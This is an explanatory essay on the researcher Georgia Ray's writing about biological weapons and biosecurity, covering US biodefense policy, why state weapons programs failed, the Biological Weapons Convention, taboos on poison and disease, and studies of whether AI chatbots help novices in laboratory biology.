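# Georgia Ray's views on global catastrophic biological risk and biosecurity priorities

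## Ray's background and the early case for preparing against biological attack

Georgia Ray is an independent researcher and essayist who writes about biological weapons, disease and existential risk. Ray has run Eukaryote Writes Blog since 2016 and posts as "eukaryote" on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where people debate catastrophic risks. The blog also covers subjects such as trees, honey and fish, but Ray calls biosecurity and independent research the "main deal".

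According to the *About* page of Ray's blog, Ray studied microbiology at The Evergreen State College, with a particular interest in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and then did a master's in biodefense at George Mason University. Ray's listed interests include existential risk, "ensuring the best possible future for humanity", and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, through evidence and reasoning, where money and work do the most good. Ray started the blog to share occasional bursts of private research, and asks readers to point out mistakes.

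Four terms recur in this writing. Biosecurity means measures against harm from biological agents, whether they are released on purpose, escape by accident or arise in nature. People use the word loosely, and *Human security as biosecurity* calls it "nebulous". Biodefense is the part of biosecurity that governments organize to prevent, detect and respond to attacks and outbreaks. A global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a biological event that causes sudden, extraordinary disaster across the world. A common definition, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, adds that governments and the private sector together could not control the event. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined.

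The threshold for a global catastrophe is subjective. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) set it at 100 million deaths in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Gregory Lewis, who wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, guesses that a biological event would have to kill about a tenth of humanity before it threatened civilization. No bioterrorist attack has come close to either figure.

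Effective altruists took up biosecurity because the possible harm is huge and, in their view, the worst cases get little attention even though governments spend billions on the field. The argument about size rests on rare events. Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from earlier work suggesting that deaths in biological and chemical terrorism follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.5, which makes an attack roughly three times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths. The chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is then 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If there is one attack a year, and a disaster of that size has a one-in-ten chance of ending in extinction, the annual extinction risk is about 1.4 in a million. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from small attacks across many orders of magnitude, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie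 themselves offer it as a first guess. They still conclude that reducing the risk is cost-effective, especially if one counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, a moral judgment that effective altruists are unusually willing to make.

### The argument from a quiet period

In "The current state of biodefense in the US", published on 13 April 2017, Ray takes the importance of the subject as given ("If you buy arguments about why risk from bioweapons is important") and asks what to conclude from how little has happened.

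By Ray's account, there had been few modern biological attacks. The countries that started biological weapons programs during the Second World War or the Cold War had dismantled them, or said they had, after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but has no verification system. The largest modern attack on American soil came in 1984, when an Oregon cult sprayed salmonella on a salad bar to keep people from voting in a local election. It sickened 750 people and killed nobody. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news offices and two senators, killing 5 people and injuring 17. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a broader review that supports Ray's account. It lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

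Ray then writes that several countries were suspected of breaking the treaty, and that a couple of terrorist groups had planned attacks but not carried them out. Printing genomes and editing genes were becoming cheaper and required less expertise, and pathogens, information and defenses were all spreading faster in a more connected world. Ray concludes that the United States was in "an unusually fortunate place" and that this was an extraordinarily good time to prepare, because the danger was serious and growing but no attack was under way.

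The argument depends on why there has been a long run without serious biological attacks. Ray attributes it to luck that is running out. But it could also be that biological weapons are very hard to make and use, and the post gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Cheaper DNA synthesis makes one step cheaper, but doesn't by itself make a weapon cheap. Ray changed position on this point after reading a book about failed weapons programs. Ray's list of favorite posts, *Getting started*, includes the review of that book and omits the April 2017 post.

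The advice is sounder than the premise behind it. Hospitals that can isolate patients, laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar microbe and stockpiles that reach people in time also help in a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident, so the money a government spent preparing for an attack would not all be wasted if none came.

Ray had already made a version of the argument in an earlier post, "Broad-spectrum biotechnologies and their implications for synthetic biosecurity". Biotechnology was flourishing and people mostly weren't using it for weapons, but in case that changed, Ray wrote, "we're going to need back-up strategies". The post discusses six candidate technologies, including bacteriophage therapy, therapeutic antibodies and RNA vaccines, which developers could in theory produce from a pathogen's genetic code alone. Most of the six are appealing because they work on many pathogens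 and so might work on one nobody has seen before. Ray warned that RNA vaccines might not work in practice as their developers hoped, though they later did in the COVID-19 pandemic. The post focuses on inventing new defenses rather than on the administrative side of preparation, which is the focus of the April 2017 post.

### What Ray took from the Blue Ribbon panel

The administrative material comes from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015). Former senator Joseph Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge chaired the panel, a bipartisan group of former senior officials. After four day-long meetings with experts, it published the report, which traces the country's weakness to one root cause, the lack of strong central leadership.

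Ray begins the summary by describing responsibility as split among "literally dozens" of agencies. The panel counted fewer, "as many as a dozen" departments and agencies, but also counted more than fifty political appointees with some part of the mission and about two dozen congressional committees with authority to oversee it. Nobody could say in advance who would run a crisis. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Department of Homeland Security took the lead, followed some of its plans and set others aside, and then the White House took over. For Ebola in 2014, the president passed over the health official whom Congress had made responsible for coordination and named a separate "czar".

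Ray's example of poor coordination also comes from Ebola. American hospitals needed to know what protective equipment their staff should wear. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had historically issued that kind of guidance, but this time the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issued it without properly consulting OSHA. Ray says the guidance was hard to follow, poorly distributed and wrong for many hospitals. The example is strong evidence because both agencies already existed and had relevant knowledge, but they didn't work together properly.

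Animal health was a less noticed gap. About 60 percent of emerging infectious diseases reach people from animals, as does every agent that the Department of Homeland Security had formally declared a material threat, except smallpox. Yet the United States had no national list of reportable diseases in domestic and wild animals like the one for people. The network of veterinary laboratories that monitors threats to livestock had struggled to keep even $10 million a year in funding.

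No agency was legally responsible for cleaning up after a release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the data and the experience but worked slowly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could work fast but was usually absent from policy discussions. After the 2001 letters, the EPA at first balked at taking responsibility for decontaminating congressional offices. The panel found that no agency had a statutory duty to decide when a contaminated place was safe to re-enter.

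Warning systems had similar problems. BioWatch, a federal program that samples the air in some major cities for certain pathogens, was slow and, by Ray's account, had not had a technical upgrade since 2003. A good system would give warning in hours instead of days. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to combine human, animal and environmental data, but the law that gave it this task did not require other agencies to share their data, and they mostly didn't.

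Ray discusses drugs and vaccines at length. Late-stage development is the long and expensive part, and the drug industry spends more than half its budget on it. According to the panel, the share was about 30 percent for the Defense Department and only 10 percent for the Department of Health and Human Services. As a more encouraging example, Ray cites the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a federal office that had worked with companies to bring twelve new countermeasures into use for $6 billion, when a single commercial drug normally costs more than $2 billion. The comparison may understate the program's cost, since it is unclear whether the $6 billion includes the companies' own spending. Ray also reports the panel's concern that emergency workers will stay home if they feel unprotected. In one survey the panel cites, 20 percent of paramedics said they would remain on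 duty without a vaccine and protective gear, and 91 percent said they would with them.

The panel wanted a single national strategy, a single budget and a single authority, to be held by the vice president. There is decent evidence for its diagnosis. In 1977 the Carter administration assigned the federal health department to write a national strategy for pandemic influenza, but the strategy didn't appear until 2005, after the White House had taken the job away from the department. The panel's complaint about the budget was also fair. It estimated that the government spent about $6 billion a year on biodefense and related hazards, but found no agreement on what counted. Outsiders have the same difficulty. One 80,000 Hours profile puts planned American biosecurity spending for 2019 at around $3 billion, while a later one, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, gives $17 billion for biodefense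 in the same year.

The choice of the vice president is less convincing. By the panel's own account, new presidents abolished their predecessors' White House biodefense posts in 2001 and 2009. A vice president's duties also depend largely on the president, so it is hard to see why this arrangement would last longer.

Less of this is Ray's own view than a quick reading suggests. Ray endorses the opening argument about the quiet, the broad need for a national strategy, and one particular bill, but presents the findings as an attempt to summarize the panel. Ray says the panel's descriptions "seemed comprehensive and accurate" and admits to not having looked into every claim. Ray also gets a few details wrong, though none that change the general picture. Ray credits the Defense Department with the judgment that China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria were failing to comply with the treaty,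 but the panel cites the State Department. Ray counts 46 recommendations, but the report has 33, which it divides into 87 smaller action items with deadlines. Ray's 46 may be the items due soonest.

### Why a small grant could matter

Ray heard of the panel through one of its funders, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Ray writes that philanthropy "isn't an obvious fit for biodefense" because governments do most of the large-scale work. A private donor cannot build a national stockpile or order two agencies to talk to each other, but it can pay for advice to the people who can.

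Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the panel, of $300,000, in April 2015. The panel estimated that the federal government spent about $6 billion a year on the field. By that February, the panel had raised only about $125,000 and had postponed its third meeting for lack of money. Open Philanthropy guessed that without its help the panel would have canceled its last two meetings and tried to publish a limited version of the report. Open Philanthropy was judging the importance of its own grant, but the postponed meeting supports its guess.

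Open Philanthropy also had reservations that Ray's post leaves out. All of the panel's early funding had come from the biodefense industry, a potential conflict of interest because its report recommended more spending on countermeasures. The panel's aims also differed somewhat from those of effective altruists. It wanted to protect the United States, and Open Philanthropy suspected that it gave relatively more weight to agents such as anthrax, which do not spread from person to person, and less to pathogens that could start a pandemic. Ray does not clearly separate these aims either, appealing to readers who worry about global catastrophe but describing a national defense program that only partly addresses that worry.

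Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.3 million in 2016 and added $500,000 in February 2017. It reasoned that the American government spends more on biosecurity than any other organization in the world, so a modest change in American policy could matter more than anything a donor might fund directly. It could cite early signs of influence, since a House defense bill and separate Senate legislation both contained language matching the panel's proposals for a White House coordinating council and a national strategy.

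Ray's post ends with the Senate bill, which Ray calls "a direct result of the report". This is a little stronger than Open Philanthropy's view that such legislation might have appeared anyway. By December 2016, according to Ray, the government had completed only 2 of the 46 recommendations, both by fully funding existing projects, and had made partial progress on 17. The bill had not changed since October. Ray saw no major downside to it and suggested that American readers contact their senators in support. George (2023), who had co-directed the panel's staff, told Congress that most of the panel's recommendations were still unmet or only partly met when COVID-19 arrived.

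## What a 2014 book on failed weapons programs changed

Two months after the post on American biodefense, Ray published a review of *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of why biological weapons programs fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is deputy director of the George Mason biodefense program where Ray later studied. Ray had long believed that biological weapons are comparatively cheap and easy to develop, but the book mostly persuaded Ray that they are not.

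### Five months of tissue culture

Ray explains the book through a failed college experiment. The plan was to infect cultured tissue cells with bacteria and bacteriophages, which first required keeping the cells alive, a routine task in laboratories around the world. The college had equipment, a little money for supplies and some frozen cells, and a student who did tissue culture professionally came to help once a week. But Ray and a fellow student had never done it, nor had their professor, and the only technician with experience was away for the summer. After five months, the cells were growing more and more slowly and the frozen stock was running out. Ray couldn't tell whether the problem was the cells, the temperature, the timing or contamination, and gave up.

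The group lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from a colleague and that written methods don't capture. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a later podcast interview, she gives the example of biologists who say their cells look "happy". An experienced person can see this but can't explain it, and may not even know it is a skill. A beginner can therefore follow a published method, fail, and not know which step went wrong.

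Institutions full of experts can lose this knowledge too. Ray retells the book's story about the Department of Energy, which was replacing parts of nuclear warheads in the late 1990s and discovered that nobody there still knew how to make a crucial foam. The records were incomplete, and the people who had made it had long since retired. Inventing a substitute took nine years and $70 million.

### How secrecy and fear stop a program from learning

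Skill passes between people slowly, through close and repeated contact. Weapons programs need a lot of that contact because living organisms are unpredictable and experience with one agent helps little with the next. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet facility whose accomplished virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American program, which started from scratch, told her they had needed about two decades.

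In Ray's summary, leaders who want to keep a program secret split it into small, distant sites and forbid scientists to discuss their work with other divisions. International collaboration mostly stops. Each site tries to be self-sufficient, which causes delays. Senior officials have to trust managers they can't easily check, and some of those managers steal or divert resources. Staff also lose progress when they move or destroy their work to avoid an inspection.

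Authoritarian management does similar damage. A scientist who expects harsh punishment for failure has a reason to make up results. The supervisor, who may have gotten the job through political favor, often doesn't understand the work well enough to notice, and has the same reason to make up results for the next person up. Managers give orders that make no scientific sense and ignore suggestions from the staff. People build tacit knowledge largely by finding out what went wrong, which is hard to do when nobody can safely report a failure.

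The American program, which ran from about 1943 to 1969, suffered less from either problem. Its scientists mixed fairly freely and developed dozens of vaccines and safety equipment that laboratories still use. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames its military failure mostly on poor collaboration between the scientists and the armed forces, early changes to its facilities, and control scattered among about a dozen agencies. Ray was amused that people were still complaining about scattered control in American biodefense.

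Ray overstates the program's failure by writing that it "failed to produce a working weapon" after 27 years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded to a limited extent in developing biological weapons, and that no other state had. Ray also admits to not fact-checking the book's case studies.

Ray adds a case that the book does not discuss, Japan's Unit 731, which tested biological agents on Chinese civilians and attacked Chinese cities. Ray puts the deaths from its attacks at 200,000 to 600,000, which would make them the largest modern use of biological weapons. Ray suggests that the unit benefited from stable leadership, ample resources and a main site, and that it used its weapons early instead of waiting to perfect them. The unit's organizational advantages fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory well, but its early use of weapons fits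 less well, because it implies that a government willing to use crude weapons on undefended people could kill on a huge scale without solving most of the problems she describes.

Ray had not looked into the case closely, and the review gets details wrong. It dates the unit to 1932–1935 but has it ending with Japan's surrender, which came in 1945. It also calls the unit the "451 Unit" at one point. *The Germy Paradox*, Ray's 2019 series on state programs, correctly places Japanese attacks in the 1940s.

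### What Ray gave up and what Ray kept

Ray quotes the April post's line about "an unusually fortunate place" and contrasts it with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that "we're not all living on borrowed time". By the end of the review, Ray accepts that getting a dangerous agent is a weapons program's smallest problem and that small groups are unlikely to succeed "now".

Ray has also dropped a favorite argument, that biodefense is critical because anyone can download the smallpox genome. Ray still doesn't find that reassuring, but no longer thinks of it as immediately a global catastrophe. The American and Soviet programs both tried to turn smallpox into a weapon and found it difficult, and the United States has enough vaccine for its whole population. Ray asks readers what they would do next if they were evil and had just received a sample, and whether they would start some tissue culture.

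Ray remained worried about biotechnology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes of "the so-called biotechnology revolution" and points to the years of hidden work behind feats such as the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Ray replies that the first attempt at anything is slow. Early genome sequencing took thousands of hours of lining up DNA letters by hand, and it has since become cheap. The comparison is limited, because reading DNA is a repetitive task that machines could take over, whereas Ray's cells died, or nearly did, for reasons nobody in the room could identify.

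In a sentence of the book that Ray calls "the crux", Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that expertise will remain a critical barrier unless new technology can make the behavior of biological materials "predictable and controllable". Ray agrees, but points out that this is the goal of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts. Ray's quotation omits a second condition, that scientists must also be able to switch easily from one agent to another. This condition makes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's test harder to pass, since a technique that made only a single virus predictable and controllable would not be enough.

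Others had noticed the same weak point. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) praised the book highly in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, but the sociologist Lynn Eden asked whether its claims about tacit knowledge would hold for CRISPR, a precise and relatively easy gene-editing method that appeared as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book. Eden wanted to know what skills the new tools would still require and how often the tools would go wrong.

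Biologists have made some progress toward predictability since then. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design complete bacteriophages, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. But the researchers based these designs on one small, well-studied phage, and no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. Ray was right to leave the question of predictability open, and these results don't settle it.

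### The treaty and the public message

If secrecy hinders weapons programs so much, a treaty that makes them hide is useful even when nobody enforces it. Ray says the Biological Weapons Convention, which critics call toothless, is "already doing very useful work" in this way. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants to add enforcement and random inspections, and Ray agrees. She says inspections can disrupt a program without catching anyone, because staff who expect a visit stop experiments and hide documents, and some of their knowledge is lost in the interruption.

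Ray also claims that the treaty is cutting off the supply of experts. Most people who worked on biological weapons before 1975 had retired by 2017, and new experts were very rare, so a state that wanted a program would have to start from scratch. This is too optimistic. The Soviet program lasted until 1992, and a scientist who was 30 that year was only 55 when Ray wrote. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself complains that American aid after the Soviet collapse helped preserve the skills of many former weapons scientists by keeping them at their old institutes, with the same colleagues and many of the same pathogens.

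The review also gets the treaty's history wrong. Quoting the book, Ray says that the American program was legal because it operated under the convention, and then that it closed when the United States ratified the convention. The program ended in 1969, three years before the treaty opened for signature. Eden makes a similar mistake. The correct history supports Ray's argument better. At the time, international law banned the use of biological weapons but not their development, so American scientists could be somewhat open about their work, unlike Soviet scientists after 1975. But the American program also disappointed its sponsors, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

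Two years later, Ray described the treaty in gloomier terms. In *The Germy Paradox*, Ray notes that the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program ever after signing it, and reports that "many believe" the convention is "nearly or entirely useless". Ray is reporting other scholars' opinion and never says whether it replaced the 2017 view. The two views are compatible, because a treaty can fail to stop a determined superpower and still make its program less effective, though it is very hard to tell from the Soviet case how much less effective.

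Ray also wants officials to change what they say in public. Ray says that groups from Japan's wartime program to al-Qaeda took up biological weapons because they learned that their enemies feared such weapons. Ray thinks that telling the world these weapons are cheap, easy and dangerous encourages people to try making them, and that the claim is mostly untrue. The book reports that after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make biological weapons, its leader speculated that the United States had exaggerated the threat on purpose to lure terrorists into wasting their time. Ray suspects that any such effect was an accident and would not rely on it.

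This advice is uncomfortable for people who raise money for biodefense, because they usually argue that the country is vulnerable. Ray had made the same argument in the April post.

### Dual-use research and what to publish

In the review, Ray comes closest to stating a policy on dual-use research, which is research intended to be beneficial that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Ray asks how low the tacit-knowledge barriers are and how low they will get, and suggests studying hobbyists who do biology outside institutions. Ray writes that there are obvious reasons not to publish everything such a study found, "but somebody ought to keep track". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is less cautious about publication and opposes restricting scientific papers, because outsiders can so rarely repeat the work from a paper alone. Ray doesn't discuss that argument, but it also depends on the tacit-knowledge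 barriers, and it gets weaker if biology becomes predictable enough to follow from written instructions.

Another difficulty Ray reports in the 2019 series, again summarizing other scholars, is that the treaty permits "defensive research" that is practically indistinguishable from offensive research. This suggests that an inspector or funder has to know something about a project's purpose, as well as its experiments, to judge it.

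Ray defended the series against the charge that it was an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In a comment on the introduction to *The Germy Paradox* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to discussing the subject in public at all, and compared it to wondering in detail why certain copycat attacks aren't more common. Ray called this "a great point" but thought the series was "alright" because none of its explanations was that an attack wouldn't be so bad or that nobody had thought of one. Ray also considered the series more theoretical than concrete, and mild compared with the many published analyses of whether countries are prepared for a given attack, which usually conclude that they aren't. The reader was partly reassured.

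But those published analyses are the kind of message that Ray called dangerous in the 2017 review, so being milder than they are is a low standard.

A better defense of Ray's series is its main message, that states have found these weapons hard to make and of little use. This is close to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants officials to say.

Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, also tried to clarify the term "infohazard". Some people were using it only for information that harms the person who knows it. Ray proposed calling that a "cognitohazard" and keeping "infohazard" for harmful information of any kind, which is how people use the word when they discuss dual-use biology.

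Ray does not appear to have published a full position on dual-use oversight, such as which experiments need approval, who should approve them, or what journals should withhold. None of the posts on Ray's Effective Altruism Forum page is about it. In an essay on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that a cry of "Info hazard!" shuts down discussion. They thank Ray for editing the essay, but that doesn't show that Ray shares their views.

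### Novices, chatbots and tacit knowledge

Ray's tissue culture story is a single anecdote. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no written methods or teaching. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

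Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. In cell culture, which Ray had failed to master, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

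So more than half of the beginners without AI did in eight weeks what Ray's group could not do in five months. They had a better laboratory, but the result still suggests a single technique is a weaker barrier than Ray's story implies. About 94 percent of them failed when they had to combine several techniques, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's emphasis on combining many kinds of expertise.

The trial is weaker evidence about AI. Only nine people finished, so Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. The chatbots are now well out of date. The trial also did not test trained biologists, teams, or any of the work of weaponizing a virus.

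Later evidence points more clearly toward a falling barrier, but mostly for computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks relevant to biosecurity as novices with only the internet. They also cite critics who argue that people overstate tacit-knowledge barriers, partly because current models can give accurate guidance on difficult virology. Neither the study nor the critics' argument shows that a beginner could do the physical work.

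One test challenges the idea of tacit knowledge itself. The leading model scored 43.8 percent on troubleshooting questions meant to probe hands-on experience, while virologists scored 22.1 percent in their own specialties. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of practice, while an AI model can. If so, some of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls tacit is merely hard to collect. Recognizing a healthy cell may be different. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who sent the chatbots more pictures did no better at cell culture.

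AI developers have become more worried. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. It also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its third level of safety precautions because of the model's demonstrated abilities. Anthropic did not believe the model needed the stricter fourth level, which it had yet to define, but was unsure how the help measured in tests translates to the real world. These ratings are cautious judgments about what a model might make possible. They don't show that a novice would succeed, but they do make Ray's "now" look like an important qualification.

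Lack of skill may not be the main barrier to biological attacks. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been too few attacks to say whether lack of knowledge or something else prevents them.

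## The 2019 series on why states have hardly used biological weapons

In September 2019, after a first year of graduate school, Ray wrote a series on Eukaryote Writes Blog about why biological weapons are so rare. If they are as cheap and deadly as people fear, Ray asked, "then where are they?" Ray called this question the Germy Paradox, after the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of aliens.

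The series also borrows the idea of a filter from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1998 that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely hard. He called this the great filter. In Ray's series, a filter is anything that might keep states from building or using biological weapons. Ray suggests that these filters could be technological, strategic or social, and asks how safe people will be if some of them go away. The answer depends on which filter matters most. If technical difficulty is the main barrier, progress in ordinary laboratories could remove it, but if armies have no use for the weapons, cheaper biotechnology might change little.

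The analogy is imperfect in that historians, unlike astronomers looking for alien civilizations, have cases to examine. They know of at least ten state weapons programs and can see roughly where each one stopped.

### Ten programs

Ray's tables on Eukaryote Writes Blog cover about a century:

| State | Active | How far the program got | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1925–1990 | Stockpiled several weapons | None |
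| Japan | 1940s | Stockpiled several weapons | Attacks on Chinese civilians |
| United States | 1942–1970 | Stockpiled several weapons | None, but crews once loaded a non-lethal weapon onto aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 1942–1956 | Finished no weapon | None |
| Canada | 1940s | Finished no weapon | None |
| France | 1940s | Finished no weapon | None |
| Israel | 1948–? | Unclear | Probably none |
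| Rhodesia | 1975–1979 | Made crude weapons | Attacks on dissidents at home |
| Iraq | 1980s–1996 | Stockpiled several weapons | None |
| South Africa | 1983–1988 | Finished no weapon | One failed attempt, on a refugee camp |

Ray concludes that no state has used biological weapons on a large scale in international war since the 1940s. Ray also concludes, more tentatively, that there were no close calls, because even the governments with stockpiles "virtually never" put the weapons into war plans or prepared to use them.

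To reach the second conclusion, Ray looks at what governments planned to do with finished weapons. Ray complains that earlier writers studied either the very few weapons that armies used in combat or every pathogen that any program experimented with, including those it soon dropped. Ray found surprisingly little evidence of plans to use the weapons. The Soviet program turned more agents into weapons than any other, yet the historians Ray relies on found no concrete Soviet war plans for them. From 1946, Britain's policy was to use biological weapons only in response to a biological or nuclear attack. The United States had the same official policy until 1956. In 1991, Saddam Hussein intended to use Iraq's weapons only to retaliate against an "unconventional" American attack.

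Much of the effort went into weapons that weren't meant to kill people. Of the twelve weapons the American program finalized, two were for use against crops, and four of the ten for use against people were meant to make them ill.

The three puzzling cases are the Soviet Union, the United States and Iraq, which built stockpiles and left them unused. They had already overcome the main technical obstacles, so something else must have held them back. Britain, Canada, France and South Africa are easier to explain because, by Ray's account, they never finished a weapon. Britain's inclusion is doubtful, though, since the same post describes infected cattle feed that Britain and the United States produced to scatter over German fields.

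### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Ray introduces close calls through the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Ray counts several dozen other times when the world came that close to nuclear war.

Ray had already written about how such near-misses arise, in *The Doomsday Machine by Daniel Ellsberg*, a review of a memoir by a former nuclear war planner best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers. In the early Cold War, American plans for "general war" called for bombing every city in the Soviet Union and China, which planners expected to kill about a fifth of the world's population. They didn't know about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Ray estimates that the real toll would have been more than 90 percent of humanity, a pessimistic figure, but grants that the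 specifics are uncertain.

Ray was most struck that nobody had set out to build such a system, and sums this up with the saying "Almost nobody is evil, almost everything is broken." The air force wanted its crews to act the moment an order came, so every plane carried the same authorization code in an envelope, and the code rarely changed. Any pilot who realized this could have led a whole base into a nuclear strike. Some Pacific bases lost contact with Washington for hours each day, and everyone in the chain of command wanted a fast response to a Soviet attack, so commanders far below the president secretly held authority to start a nuclear war.

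The institutions behind the biological programs in Ray's 2017 review were also dysfunctional, but this mostly hindered the weapons effort. In the nuclear case, institutions had similar failings while their weapons worked and were ready to launch. A garbled message or a reckless officer can't easily start a biological war if no one has included biological weapons in the military's plans.

This is the closest Ray came before 2025 to comparing biological risk with other existential risks. Ray compares how near each kind of weapon has come to being used, but gives no probability for either danger.

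### Is there a taboo?

For the first filter, difficulty, Ray refers readers back to the 2017 review of *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The second filter is that states may avoid biological weapons because they find them repugnant, whether or not the weapons work. Ray worries about relying on this, since taboos exist "at the whim of the culture". Ray sorts the scholarly explanations into two schools.

According to the humaneness hypothesis, people reject biological weapons as needlessly cruel. An early example from modern times is the Lieber Code of 1863, a set of rules for the United States Army that ruled out poison "in any way" and forbade inflicting suffering for its own sake. The code influenced the Hague Conventions and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

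The hypothesis requires that disease is a worse way to be hurt than a bullet or a bomb, that biological weapons are more likely to hit civilians, or both. In support of the first claim, Ray finds some evidence that soldiers exposed to gas in the First World War had more post-traumatic stress, and smallpox takes days to kill. But early American critics of the ban on poison pointed out that navies sink ships and let the sailors drown. Many infected people also recover completely, unlike many people hit by shells. A few writers argue that banning any effective weapon is cruel because it makes wars last longer. Ray notes that a taboo depends on how cruel people think a weapon is, so these comparisons may not matter much.

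Japan attacked civilians with biological weapons, and Cold War programs had cities and farms among their targets. Drawing on Ellsberg, Ray argues that sparing civilians "cannot have been a military priority", because the United States and the Soviet Union kept plans to destroy cities with nuclear weapons even after they had agreed to give up biological ones. This is a strong objection to the idea that governments gave up the weapons for humane reasons, but a weaker one to the idea that soldiers or the public would have recoiled from using them.

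If people object to biological weapons because they are cruel, states should be more comfortable with non-lethal ones, and Ray thinks the record partly supports this. The American, Soviet and Japanese programs all worked on weapons against crops or livestock, and non-lethal weapons for use on people were a major part of the American program. But states also have a military reason to want non-lethal weapons. Ray mentions elsewhere in the series that an army may find it harder to care for thousands of sick soldiers than to bury and replace dead ones, so the preference is only weak evidence that states were concerned about cruelty.

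The other school, which Ray calls the treachery hypothesis, traces the taboo to a much older horror of poison and disease as secret, unfair and evil. People may have evolved a disgust at contamination because it kept their ancestors alive. Hindu laws of war from about 600 AD reflect this aversion, Christians associated poison with the devil and witchcraft, and some South American peoples allowed poisoned arrows for hunting but not for war. Ray doubts that compassion explains such old rules, given how badly ordinary weapons maimed people before modern medicine. However, neither the Bible nor the Quran forbids poison in its rules on war, and European writers defended its use until 1737, centuries after the first official prohibitions.

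Ray finds this hypothesis "generally robust" but sees two gaps in it. First, it seems absurd for armies to shun a weapon because it is too powerful. The political scientist Richard Price offers a possible answer, that poison was never very effective. Second, if the horror comes from mystery, it should have faded as biology explained disease. Ray doesn't know why it hasn't, or why no similar taboo protects people from fire and explosives.

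People have often thought poison and disease acceptable against those they considered subhuman, though not against equals. Ray mentions this in a survey of the treachery literature, but it deserves more attention, because the known cases of use fit it well. Japan attacked Chinese civilians, Rhodesia's white-minority government attacked dissidents at home, and operatives from apartheid South Africa's program tried to sicken people in a refugee camp. In an older Eukaryote Writes Blog post about smallpox in the Americas, Ray says that colonizers repeatedly used the disease as a weapon against Native Americans, though Ray is unsure how much this added to the death toll. But these victims also had little means of striking back in kind, so a government that feared only retaliation would have chosen much the same targets.

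### How taboos wear away

Ray estimates the strength of the biological taboo by looking at the chemical one, because law and policy usually treat the two kinds of weapon together. The chemical taboo has failed repeatedly, from the gas attacks of the First World War to as many as 161 attacks in Syria. Ray reports the view that each Syrian attack probably lowered the political and psychological barriers to the next.

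According to the political scientist Susan Martin, American politicians justified using defoliants in Vietnam by appealing to one norm to override another. They presented spraying plants as the acceptable alternative to using nuclear weapons, which were taboo, and so weakened the taboo on chemical weapons. Other scholars see Vietnam as one of a series of incidents that have gradually eroded the taboos on both chemical and biological weapons.

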